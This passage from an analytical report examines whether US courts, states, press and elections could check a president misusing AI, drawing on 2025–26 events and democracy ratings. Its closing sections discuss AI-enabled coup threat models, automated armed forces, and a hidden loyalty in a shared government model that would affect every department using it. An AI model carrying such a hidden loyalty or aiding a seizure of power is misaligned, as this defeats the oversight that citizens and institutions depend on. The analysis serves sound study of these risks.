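Trump called up National Guard troops from Illinois, and brought others from Texas, whose governor supported him, to protect immigration officers around Chicago. A trial judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and on 23 December the Supreme Court refused, by 6–3, to lift the block in Trump v. Illinois. The law Trump used lets the president call up the Guard when he can't enforce federal law with the "regular forces". The government argued that this term meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, but the Court thought it probably meant the full-time military. On that reading,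 the president can use this law only where the military could legally enforce federal law but isn't able to, and the government hadn't shown that soldiers had any such authority in Illinois.

Eight days later Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The states had won, but by then troops had been in Los Angeles for about half a year.

The ruling was interim, covered a single statute, and leaves presidents other options. It didn't limit the Insurrection Act, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed only with the result, noted that the Court's reading might lead presidents to send regular soldiers instead. Friendly governors can also deploy their own troops, as Tennessee's did in Memphis. In Washington, D.C., which has no governor, a judge ruled the deployment unlawful in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue into 2026, partly because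 of the president's special authority over the capital.

The president may not need soldiers. In the winter of 2025–26 DHS sent about 3,000 immigration officers to Minnesota, far more than the Guard troops the administration had wanted to send to Chicago. Minnesota argued that an operation this large violated its constitutional independence, but on 31 January a federal judge refused to stop it. The administration wound the operation down in February, after federal officers had shot and killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, causing national outrage.

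Federal officers are expensive to hire and limited in number. If AI and drones could do much of their work, DHS could run operations like Minnesota's in several states at once, and a governor's control of the Guard would matter less.

### Refusing to hand over data

States have had more success in withholding records, when they still controlled them.

In 2025 the Justice Department began demanding complete voter lists from states, including driving licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It said it wanted to check whether states were removing ineligible voters. Texas and some other states complied, and the department sued more than 20 that didn't. In early 2026 federal judges dismissed its suits against California, Oregon and Michigan. The Michigan judge, a Trump appointee, held that the 1960 civil rights law the department relied on didn't cover a list the state had made itself.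 The government appealed.

The federal government can still act on the data it has. In October 2026 it gave California a list of more than 20,000 alleged noncitizens and 48 hours to separate them from the other voters on its rolls, then sued the state. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*, a tracker run by supporters of Democratic attorneys general, says the government offered no evidence that the people named were ineligible. Computers can easily match records on this scale, but the matching often confuses people with similar names and fails to recognize people who have recently become citizens. Because states run elections, a state official still has to agree before anyone on the list is kept from voting.

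The Agriculture Department similarly demanded the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had received food stamps since 2020. More than half the states complied. Others sued, and in October 2025 a judge stopped the department from cutting off their funding for refusing, finding that the law probably didn't allow the department to share the data as widely as it planned.

The states were too late to withhold health records because they had already given Medicaid data to federal health officials, as they must to be paid. Those officials passed the data to DHS in June 2025 without asking the states, so the states were left arguing in court about how much of it immigration officers could use.

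States may also be sharing data without realising it. In August 2025 Illinois found that Flock, a company that runs number-plate cameras for local police, had given federal border officers access to Illinois data despite a state law restricting its use. In November Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats warned governors that immigration officers were searching state driving records through a shared police network, often without state leaders knowing. A state can close such a connection with a few technical changes, provided someone checks who is using it.

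A state that refuses to share its records protects only people in that state. A model trained on records from 28 states will still work well in those 28, and the government can buy some of the data the others withhold, such as addresses. But a missing state leaves a serious gap in a national database, and if a data request ends up in court, the public at least learns what the government is trying to build.

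### The case for one national rule

The administration makes three main arguments for a single AI law. The first is that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for new companies without large legal departments. The second is that some states push their political views into models that people use everywhere. The third is that a state as large as California can end up regulating the whole country, even though voters in Ohio have no say over its legislature. The first and third arguments are strong when applied to the design of frontier models, because a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state. National security is also a federal responsibility, and the federal government knows far more about foreign threats than California's government does.

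The patchwork of state AI laws is less of a burden for frontier developers than the administration suggests. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and both laws apply mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford to file reports in two states. Start-ups have stronger grounds to object to laws like Colorado's, which cover many ordinary uses of AI.

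Overlapping state and federal rules help guard against a president misusing AI. If a company reports a dangerous incident only to a federal agency whose head the president can dismiss, the White House can keep the report quiet, but it has no such control over a New York state official. Separate state laws also make it harder for a president to reward a cooperative company by ignoring its violations.

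But states can also threaten liberty. They can use AI to watch their own residents, and their attorneys general, most of whom are elected, may pursue an unpopular company for publicity. Southern states invoked their independence for decades to defend segregation, until federal courts and troops intervened.

Congress could meet much of the case for uniform rules by setting one standard for how developers test and describe their models, while letting states receive the same reports, protect whistleblowers and sue companies that lie. The WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, expects any preemption law to need bipartisan compromise. Democrats are about to control both houses, so they can insist on terms like these. States would also keep control of their own police and records. Even Trump's order asked Congress not to interfere with the states' own use of AI.

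## The press, leaks and public knowledge

Courts, Congress and the states can't check a use of AI they don't know about. The ACLU's successful lawsuit over phone records, for example, depended on an order that Edward Snowden had leaked. Journalists often provide that information. They can publish without standing to sue, a majority in Congress or the president's signature, but they need a document or someone inside the government who will talk.

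### From leaked emails to a lawsuit

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that DHS had not announced. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match and shows the person's name and other details.

In September, Democratic senators wrote to ICE to ask how accurate the app was and what law allowed its use. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over its immigration raids and listed use of the app among the practices they considered illegal. They said officers had used it more than 100,000 times. Weeks later, Democrats introduced a bill to ban immigration officers from using face recognition, but Congress hasn't passed it.

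DHS disclosed the app seven months after the leak, in the annual list of AI uses that agencies have to publish. These lists leave out national security systems, so a leak may be the only way anyone learns of an intelligence agency's model. Such a leak is much less likely than one about Mobile Fortify, which officers used on city streets in front of people who were filming them. Only a few analysts might run a model on intercepted messages, and any of them could go to prison for describing it.

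### Reporters at the Pentagon and the White House

For decades, reporters with Pentagon passes had desks inside the building and walked between its press offices without an escort. Early in 2025 the department said it wanted to reduce unauthorised disclosures, and in October it adopted a policy that let it treat reporters as security risks for soliciting information that officials weren't authorised to release, even if the information was unclassified. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, according to Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*. The outlets that refused included Fox News, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used to work.

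The New York Times sued, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman struck down the main provisions. He found them too vague and concluded that their real purpose was "to weed out disfavored journalists". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026) reports that on the next working day the Pentagon closed the reporters' workspace and required an escort for every visit, arguing that the ruling had left it unable to screen reporters for security risks. Friedman blocked the escort rule in April and again in June, and each time an appeals court let the Pentagon enforce it while the litigation continued. In July the appeals judges reasoned that a rule applying to all reporters was probably too mild to count as retaliation against one newspaper.

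The White House began excluding the Associated Press from some events in February 2025 because the agency still used the name "Gulf of Mexico". The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called covering the White House a privilege and said she would hold outlets accountable for lies. In April a judge ordered the White House to end the ban, but in June an appeals panel suspended most of that order by two votes to one, according to *AP reporters barred from White House events over editorial style policy* (2025), from the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Judges Rao and Katsas, who later ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic, held that a president may choose which journalists enter the Oval Office, even based on their views. The full appeals court left that ruling in place in July.

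In September 2026 the White House went further and barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from its grounds. A judge rejected the administration's national security claims and restored the outlets' access for 14 days (Boggs and Thomas, 2026, *Judge temporarily restores outlets’ White House access as reporters continue seeking entry*). The administration then restricted press coverage of the president's trips outside Washington, according to Schroeder's *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access* (2026). On 13 October the outlets won again, and until a trial, Trump can't ban news organisations for coverage he dislikes (Folkenflik, 2026, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now*).

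Reporters who lose access to the Pentagon report more slowly and less accurately. Chris Meagher, a former Pentagon spokesman, testified that informal contact had let his staff correct reporters' misunderstandings early. But reporters can still cover secrets, because such stories depend more on the safety of sources than on access to the building. In February 2026, four months after most Pentagon reporters had handed in their passes, news organisations reported Claude's part in the Maduro raid.

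### Searches and subpoenas

On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers the federal workforce, and took her phone, two laptops and other devices. According to *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, this was the first search of a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation. The agents were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor whom prosecutors later charged with passing classified information to Natanson. The agents told her she wasn't the target.

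Natanson had received information from more than 1,200 confidential sources in over 120 agencies and sub-agencies during the previous year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026). A magistrate judge had rejected broader versions of the warrant and limited it to records connected with Perez-Lugones, but Natanson's devices probably also held material from many other sources. The government wanted its own "filter team" to separate the records covered by the warrant from the rest, arguing that a judge might fail to recognise classified information and hand it back to her. The magistrate ruled that the court would do this itself, and in May a second judge agreed. The magistrate also criticised prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches for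 journalists' materials.

The Justice Department also tried to make reporters identify their sources:

- In March 2026 it subpoenaed three Wall Street Journal reporters over an article about the Iran war. It dropped those subpoenas in June, along with one to a Washington Post reporter, after the newspapers objected in court, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026).
- On 10 July it served subpoenas on phone companies for several New York Times reporters' records, and ordered the reporters to testify. It withdrew these demands on 23 July.

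Acting attorney general Todd Blanche defended the Journal subpoenas by saying that any witness to the illegal leaking of classified material, including a reporter, should expect one. CPJ condemns Trump's order for DOJ to subpoena journalists (2026), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, cites a CNN report that Trump ordered the subpoenas with a sticky note marked "treason".

Some leaks endanger people, and earlier presidents pursued leaks too. Under President Obama, the Justice Department secretly obtained records for more than 20 Associated Press phone lines. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the First Amendment doesn't excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, and Congress has never passed a general law to protect them. A Justice Department rule from 2021 had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records, but the administration withdrew it in 2025. The newspapers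 did well in the disputes of 2026, but that may not reassure an official who is deciding whether to call one of them and has to worry about future subpoenas.

### Broadcast licences and lawsuits

Television stations, unlike newspapers, need a federal licence. Brendan Carr, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January 2025, quickly revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC that his predecessor had dismissed. One was that CBS had misleadingly edited an interview with Kamala Harris. Trump had sued CBS over the same interview, and in July 2025 its owner, Paramount, paid $16 million to settle. Three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's $8 billion merger. Carr said the two matters were unrelated.

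In September 2025 Carr attacked the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said broadcasters could act "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day, then brought it back within a week after a public backlash. Carr argues that companies using public airwaves must serve the public interest. The law does require this, but it also forbids the FCC to censor them. A regulator can get around that ban if a company gives in before the regulator issues an order. Since Slaughter, a commissioner who resisted the White House would also risk dismissal.

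Trump has also sued The Wall Street Journal over an article on his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and The New York Times for $15 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ issues rare subpoenas to Wall Street Journal over alleged leaking*. A judge rejected the first Times complaint as far too long, and Trump filed a shorter one. Presidents can sue over false statements but rarely win, because a public official must prove that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A newspaper can wait for that ruling more easily than a company that needs federal approval for a merger.

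### Asking the government for records

Reporters can sometimes get government information without a leak. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for records, and the agency generally has 20 working days to respond. But agencies had a backlog of about 267,000 requests at the end of September 2024, before Trump returned to office.

Some agencies have since cut the staff who answer Freedom of Information Act requests. When CNN asked the Office of Personnel Management for records in February 2025, an official replied, "Good luck with that, they just got rid of the entire privacy team." In April the health department put the records staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on leave, saying it would centralise the work to improve efficiency. DOGE argued that the Act didn't apply to it. A judge thought it probably did, but the Supreme Court limited how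 much evidence the plaintiffs could demand.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and companies' confidential business information, so even a fully staffed records office could withhold much of what a reporter would want to know about AI. The Act works better for ordinary paperwork such as training manuals, invoices and privacy assessments. These records rarely reveal how a model reaches its conclusions, but they can show that an agency is using it.

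### Measuring press freedom

Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025 and 64th in 2026. The ranking combines a count of abuses against journalists with a questionnaire about politics, law, economics, culture and safety that journalists, academics and other specialists answer. It therefore depends heavily on expert opinion. A country can also fall in the ranking because others improve.

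The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker instead documents individual incidents. By mid-December it had recorded 170 assaults on journalists in 2025, 160 of them by law enforcement, many at protests over immigration raids. That count is more concrete, but it covers only incidents that come to the tracker's attention and can't include sources who decided not to contact a journalist.

In a September 2025 Gallup poll, only 28% of Americans and 8% of Republicans said they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media. An accurate story about government misuse of AI may therefore have little effect on the voters whose opinion matters most to a Republican president.

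### Finding sources and searching records with AI

The FBI built its case against Perez-Lugones partly by finding five occasions on which he had opened classified information that later appeared in articles Natanson had written or co-written. An AI model could check every employee's access records against every published story. If 300 people had opened a leaked report, the access log alone wouldn't reveal the source. But if three stories drew on three different reports, only a handful of people might have opened all three reports.

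The same method could easily lead the government to accuse the wrong person, since officials who work on the same subject read many of the same documents. An innocent analyst might lose a clearance without learning why. Even a false accusation may be useful to a government that mainly wants to discourage leaks.

AI also helps reporters. In 2024 The New York Times used it to find the important passages in more than 400 hours of leaked recordings of election activists. A small newsroom can now search a million pages of contracts for an unfamiliar surveillance product, though someone still has to check each result against the original document. Reporters have to be careful where they upload a leak, because a court can order an AI company to keep and produce its users' data. In 2025 the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI made the company preserve chats that users had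 deleted.

### Government propaganda and AI persuasion

A president can also try to drown out a story. Rozenshtein imagines a 2027 scandal in which a White House system floods social media with messages tailored to each reader. A parent in Ohio gets fake crime statistics, while a law student next door reads that the investigation threatens due process. Under the Supreme Court's government speech doctrine, the First Amendment doesn't restrict what the government says, and Rozenshtein finds no case law limiting how much it says.

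The White House already publishes altered images. In January 2026 it posted a photograph of a lawyer, Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to make her appear to be sobbing. Federal officers had arrested her after a protest in Minnesota. When asked about the image, a White House spokesman replied that "the memes will continue".

Congress's spending laws forbid agencies to pay for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. In 2005 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that television segments that hid their government origin broke this rule. The Justice Department told agencies it disagreed, and GAO could not overrule it.

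Experiments show that AI can change political opinions. In the largest, Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. On average, the models moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A model optimised for persuasion moved them by about 16, but nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. A month after conversations with one model, about two fifths of the effect remained.

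Chatbots changed voters' opinions of candidates less in the United States than in Canada or Poland. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar tests with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who favoured the other side by around 10 points.

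These results apply less to a flood of government posts. The participants had agreed to hold a conversation and usually heard only one side, whereas people can scroll past a post or read a reply to it. Still, in three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai and colleagues' *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* (2025) found that reading AI-written arguments shifted opinions about as much as reading arguments by ordinary people. But none of these experiments tested messages that openly came from a government, which many readers would distrust. Newer models may also be more persuasive than those tested. The closest real equivalent to the conversation experiments would be a government chatbot that people have to use to ask about their benefits and that also defends the president's policies.

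The president's opponents can also use AI to persuade people, so control over what people see may matter more than the quality of the messages. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. The experiment didn't involve government pressure, but it shows why a president might want influence over a platform's algorithm.

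The First Amendment forbids officials to coerce a platform into hiding critical posts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2024 case about New York officials and the National Rifle Association, but coercion is difficult to prove. Weeks later, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Court threw out a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials had caused the removal of their posts or would probably do so again.

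## Whether the checks would hold together

A president who gets past one check may still be stopped by another, so the greatest danger is that several fail at once. Political scientists have tried to measure how well American checks work as a whole, although they didn't design their ratings with AI in mind.

### What the democracy ratings show

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores nearly every country from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. The index combines measures of the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, and how far courts and the legislature restrain the executive. Much of the data comes from more than 4,200 experts, who answer narrow questions about countries they know, such as whether the legislature would investigate wrongdoing by the executive. They answer mostly on scales from 0 to 4, and a statistical model then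 adjusts for some experts scoring more harshly than others.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, moving the country from 20th to 51st out of 179. It was the largest one-year fall in American data going back to 1789. A fall that large took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about ten in India under Narendra Modi.

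Congress accounts for much of the drop. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century, while judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores barely moved, but V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote.

Two other ratings fell much less than V-Dem's. In 2025 the American score dropped from 84 to 81 out of 100 at Freedom House, a democracy advocacy group, and from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10 at the Economist Intelligence Unit, according to a table from the Pew Research Center. V-Dem's index probably fell further because it gives so much weight to restraints on the executive. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) describes another index, from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, that puts American democracy at its lowest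 in 50 years of measurement.

Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists at American universities, asking them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that it had risen to 60 by July 2026, level with Mexico's rating and well below Britain's 83. Of the 568 experts who replied, 55% thought the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, 41% thought it had tilted elections with weak checks, and 3% thought the checks were strong.

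American political scientists lean Democratic, which may lower their ratings of a Republican presidency. But in a survey of the public that month, 32% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats also chose tilted elections with weak checks. The two groups may have meant different things, since only a quarter of Republicans thought elections were largely free of fraud.

### Do experts exaggerate the decline?

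Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at signs of democratic health that require little judgement, such as how well ruling parties do in elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. Expert ratings may show a decline because experts who keep reading about a global crisis of democracy mark down their own countries. Or leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that election results don't capture. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* also raises the possibility of expert bias, questioning the decline V-Dem recorded in Ukraine under a government that held fairly free elections and did not arrest opposition leaders.

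Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the idea on 334 V-Dem experts. About half answered questions about democracy around the world before questions about the country they knew best. They rated that country 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), while experts who got the questions in the opposite order rated theirs 0.35. The difference could easily be due to chance. However, thinking about global democracy did make the experts more pessimistic about their country's restaurants, by 0.08.

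The experiment is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter. Its margin of error is wide enough that the effect on democracy ratings could be as large as the one on restaurants, and a single survey question is a much weaker influence than years of bad news. Several of the researchers also help run V-Dem. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Helmke and Rau found no signs of bias in 19 rounds of Bright Line Watch surveys, but they acknowledge that they could not test Little and Meng's theory directly.

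The criticism applies better to claims about the whole world than to the United States in 2025. In a commentary for the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators called some of the report's conclusions about global decline overstated, noting that the liberal democracy scores of 175 of the 179 countries had not changed significantly in a year. But they accepted the American decline and called it "the big story".

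Some of the events behind that fall are also documented, such as President Trump's unlawful dismissal of inspectors general and his administration's violations of court orders. But experts must judge how much these events should lower a score, so the fall itself is more certain than its size.

The United States looks healthier by Little and Meng's kind of evidence, because the president's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. The result shows that voters can still defeat the party in power, but it is much weaker evidence of what a president can do between elections, when most uses of AI would take place.

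### How often declining democracies recover

Nord and colleagues at V-Dem report that roughly 70% of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave have later reversed, most of them around the end of the first electoral cycle. Recovery was more likely where courts, legislatures and fair elections still had some force, and where people made use of them through a united opposition, independent media and peaceful mass protest.

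In Brazil, a nine-party coalition helped Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeat President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and Bolsonaro has since been imprisoned for an attempted coup. Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party from government in 2023. Two years later, Poland's score was still below its 2015 level, partly because the new government has struggled to undo what its predecessor did.

A reversal means only that a country started to improve, and the improvement may not last. Zambia became a democracy again after an election in 2021, but by 2025 V-Dem again classified it as an autocracy, though a borderline one. In an essay, the political scientists Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr call democratic resilience a myth. The United States' score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and had recovered only to 0.79 by 2023.

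Bright Line Watch's experts think much depends on the next presidential election. They expect a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and a fall to 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican wins.

These past recoveries may be a poor guide to a future in which AI does much of the government's work. Orbán and Bolsonaro needed officials, police and soldiers throughout their time in office. A leader who had replaced many of them with AI before the first election would have less to fear from a hostile public.

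### Why counting the checks is misleading

The United States has many checks on a president, but if they tend to fail for the same reasons, it isn't safe to assume that at least one of them will work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are five checks, any one of which can stop a president from misusing AI, and that each fails 30% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all five would fail and the president would succeed in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts, which is about one in 400.

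Now suppose that 20% of attempts take place during a national emergency. In an emergency each check fails 90% of the time, and otherwise it fails only 15% of the time. The average failure rate is still 30%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, so anyone studying the checks one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that all five fail is now:

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.118

That is 11.8%, or nearly 50 times as high, and almost all of it comes from emergencies. Adding another check helps very little if emergencies weaken it too:

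| Checks | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Five with unrelated failures | 0.24% |
| Five that emergencies weaken | 11.8% |
| The same five, plus a sixth that emergencies weaken | 10.6% |
| The same five, plus a sixth that always fails 30% of the time | 3.5% |

The real numbers are unknown, and the example is too optimistic in one respect, because many checks can't stop anything alone. A court usually needs a leak or an official disclosure before it can act against a secret programme. If stopping the programme takes both exposure and a court order, and each works 70% of the time, the programme will survive just over half the time, even if the failures are independent. On the other hand, when one check fails, people may try harder to make another work. For example, states that can't get help from Congress can sue.

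Several things could plausibly make American checks fail together:

- **One-party control.** A Congress run by the president's party is less likely to issue subpoenas, reject nominees or defend dismissed watchdogs. Governors from that party may also lend the president their troops and voter records.
- **Emergencies.** In a war or after a terrorist attack, judges defer more to the president and members of Congress don't want to look weak. Companies and soldiers also find it harder to refuse.
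- **Secrecy.** If nobody outside the executive knows about a surveillance model, courts, committees and states have nothing to act on.
- **Fear of reprisal.** An official who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may keep quiet, and so may an AI company that saw what happened to Anthropic.

These causes can also occur together, since a war creates both an emergency and more secrecy. AI could add another cause if most departments use the same model, because a hidden loyalty or a misreading of the law in that model would affect all of them at once.

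Some checks avoid at least part of this problem. A president can't dismiss a federal judge or a state attorney general, and the change in Congress in January 2027 will end one-party control in Washington. Secrecy is harder to avoid, because judges, state officials and the new committee chairs all depend on someone to tell them what the executive is doing. An independent technical reviewer with access to classified systems would therefore add more protection than another body that has to rely on leaks.

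### Slow erosion and a sudden seizure of power

How quickly a check works matters as much as how often it works:

| Time needed | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Soldiers and officials who refuse, emergency court orders | South Korea's parliament voted down martial law in about two and a half hours, while some officers held back |
| Weeks or months | Preliminary injunctions, congressional hearings, press investigations | Anthropic won an injunction 27 days after the first order against it |
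| Years | Elections, new laws, final court rulings | Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years after Edward Snowden's leak |

When erosion is slow, voters have time to see the results, plaintiffs to appeal, and reporters to find sources. But a president also has time to weaken these slower checks, and each step may be too small or too plainly lawful for an officer to refuse an order or a judge to issue an emergency ruling. Over several years, a government could start using AI to watch its critics, then replace the officials who objected and threaten the newspapers that reported it.

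In a sudden seizure of power, only the fastest checks matter. An election two years away can't protect a legislature that armed forces are already surrounding. A court can rule within hours, as the Supreme Court did when it blocked deportations from Texas in April 2025, but someone has to carry out its order. The outcome then depends on the people at the scene and their commanders, and an automated army would operate without them.

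AI most directly threatens the checks that must work quickly, such as officers refusing to take part in a coup. Partly automating the armed forces might have little effect on the slow erosion of checks but make a coup much easier if the automated units were near the capital. Slow erosion can also make a coup easier, because a president who has spent years removing officers and lawyers who object will face fewer refusals during one.

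### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

Few numerical estimates of the probability of a coup have been published, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give none in their Forethought report. They argue that AI could remove a plotter's need for many willing helpers, which depends on governments handing AI a large share of military and security work without adequate safeguards. If AI does remove that need, decades without a coup are much weaker evidence that the next decade will be safe.

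The closest thing to an estimate comes from Bright Line Watch, whose experts gave an average 8% chance that by 2032 the United States will be a country whose leaders "can't be voted out and face no real checks". That covers every way it could happen, most of which don't involve AI. The figure may be too high, because the group has found that its experts tend to overestimate the chance of bad events. It could be too low if the experts were picturing a government with roughly today's AI.

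Bright Line Watch also collected forecasts of narrower events in 2027–28 from its experts, from users of the prediction site Metaculus and from AI forecasting systems:

- They put the chance that the government suspends habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, at between 4% and 11%.
- They disagreed more about whether the president or another official will tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. Metaculus users put the chance at 45%. The AI systems and the experts, after an adjustment for their usual pessimism, put it at between 11% and 24%.

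Such an instruction would fall well short of a coup. But even the lower estimates are worrying, because every court victory described so far depends on the executive obeying judges.

The case that the checks would hold starts with the November election, which the president's party lost heavily. In July, 82% of Bright Line Watch's experts were confident that votes nationwide would be counted as voters intended. The administration has also given way after some of its biggest defeats in court. It withdrew the National Guard from Chicago after losing in the Supreme Court. When it lost on tariffs, it turned to a different statute, which it would not have needed if the president had been ready to ignore the courts.

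The federal system also makes a coup harder. States run elections and command their own police, so someone who seized the White House and the Capitol would still have to deal with fifty state governments. Competition between AI companies gives some protection too. A hidden loyalty in one company's model wouldn't affect its rivals' models, and investigators could use the rivals' models to look for the hidden loyalty. The government would remove that protection if it merged the leading developers into one project. But competition has done little to limit how the Pentagon uses AI, because it let the Pentagon replace the one company that refused.

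Government adopts AI slowly, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that a coup is close. DOGE was sorting emails with an outdated model in 2025, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. American soldiers, police and prison guards are still human. For the next year or two, a president who tried to seize power would need thousands of them to cooperate, much as President Yoon did in South Korea.

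The protection from slow adoption may not last, because federal use of AI is growing quickly and the White House wants the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to buy the best models faster. Slow adoption also does little to prevent quieter misuse. A few dozen analysts with a good model and purchased data could already monitor a president's opponents.
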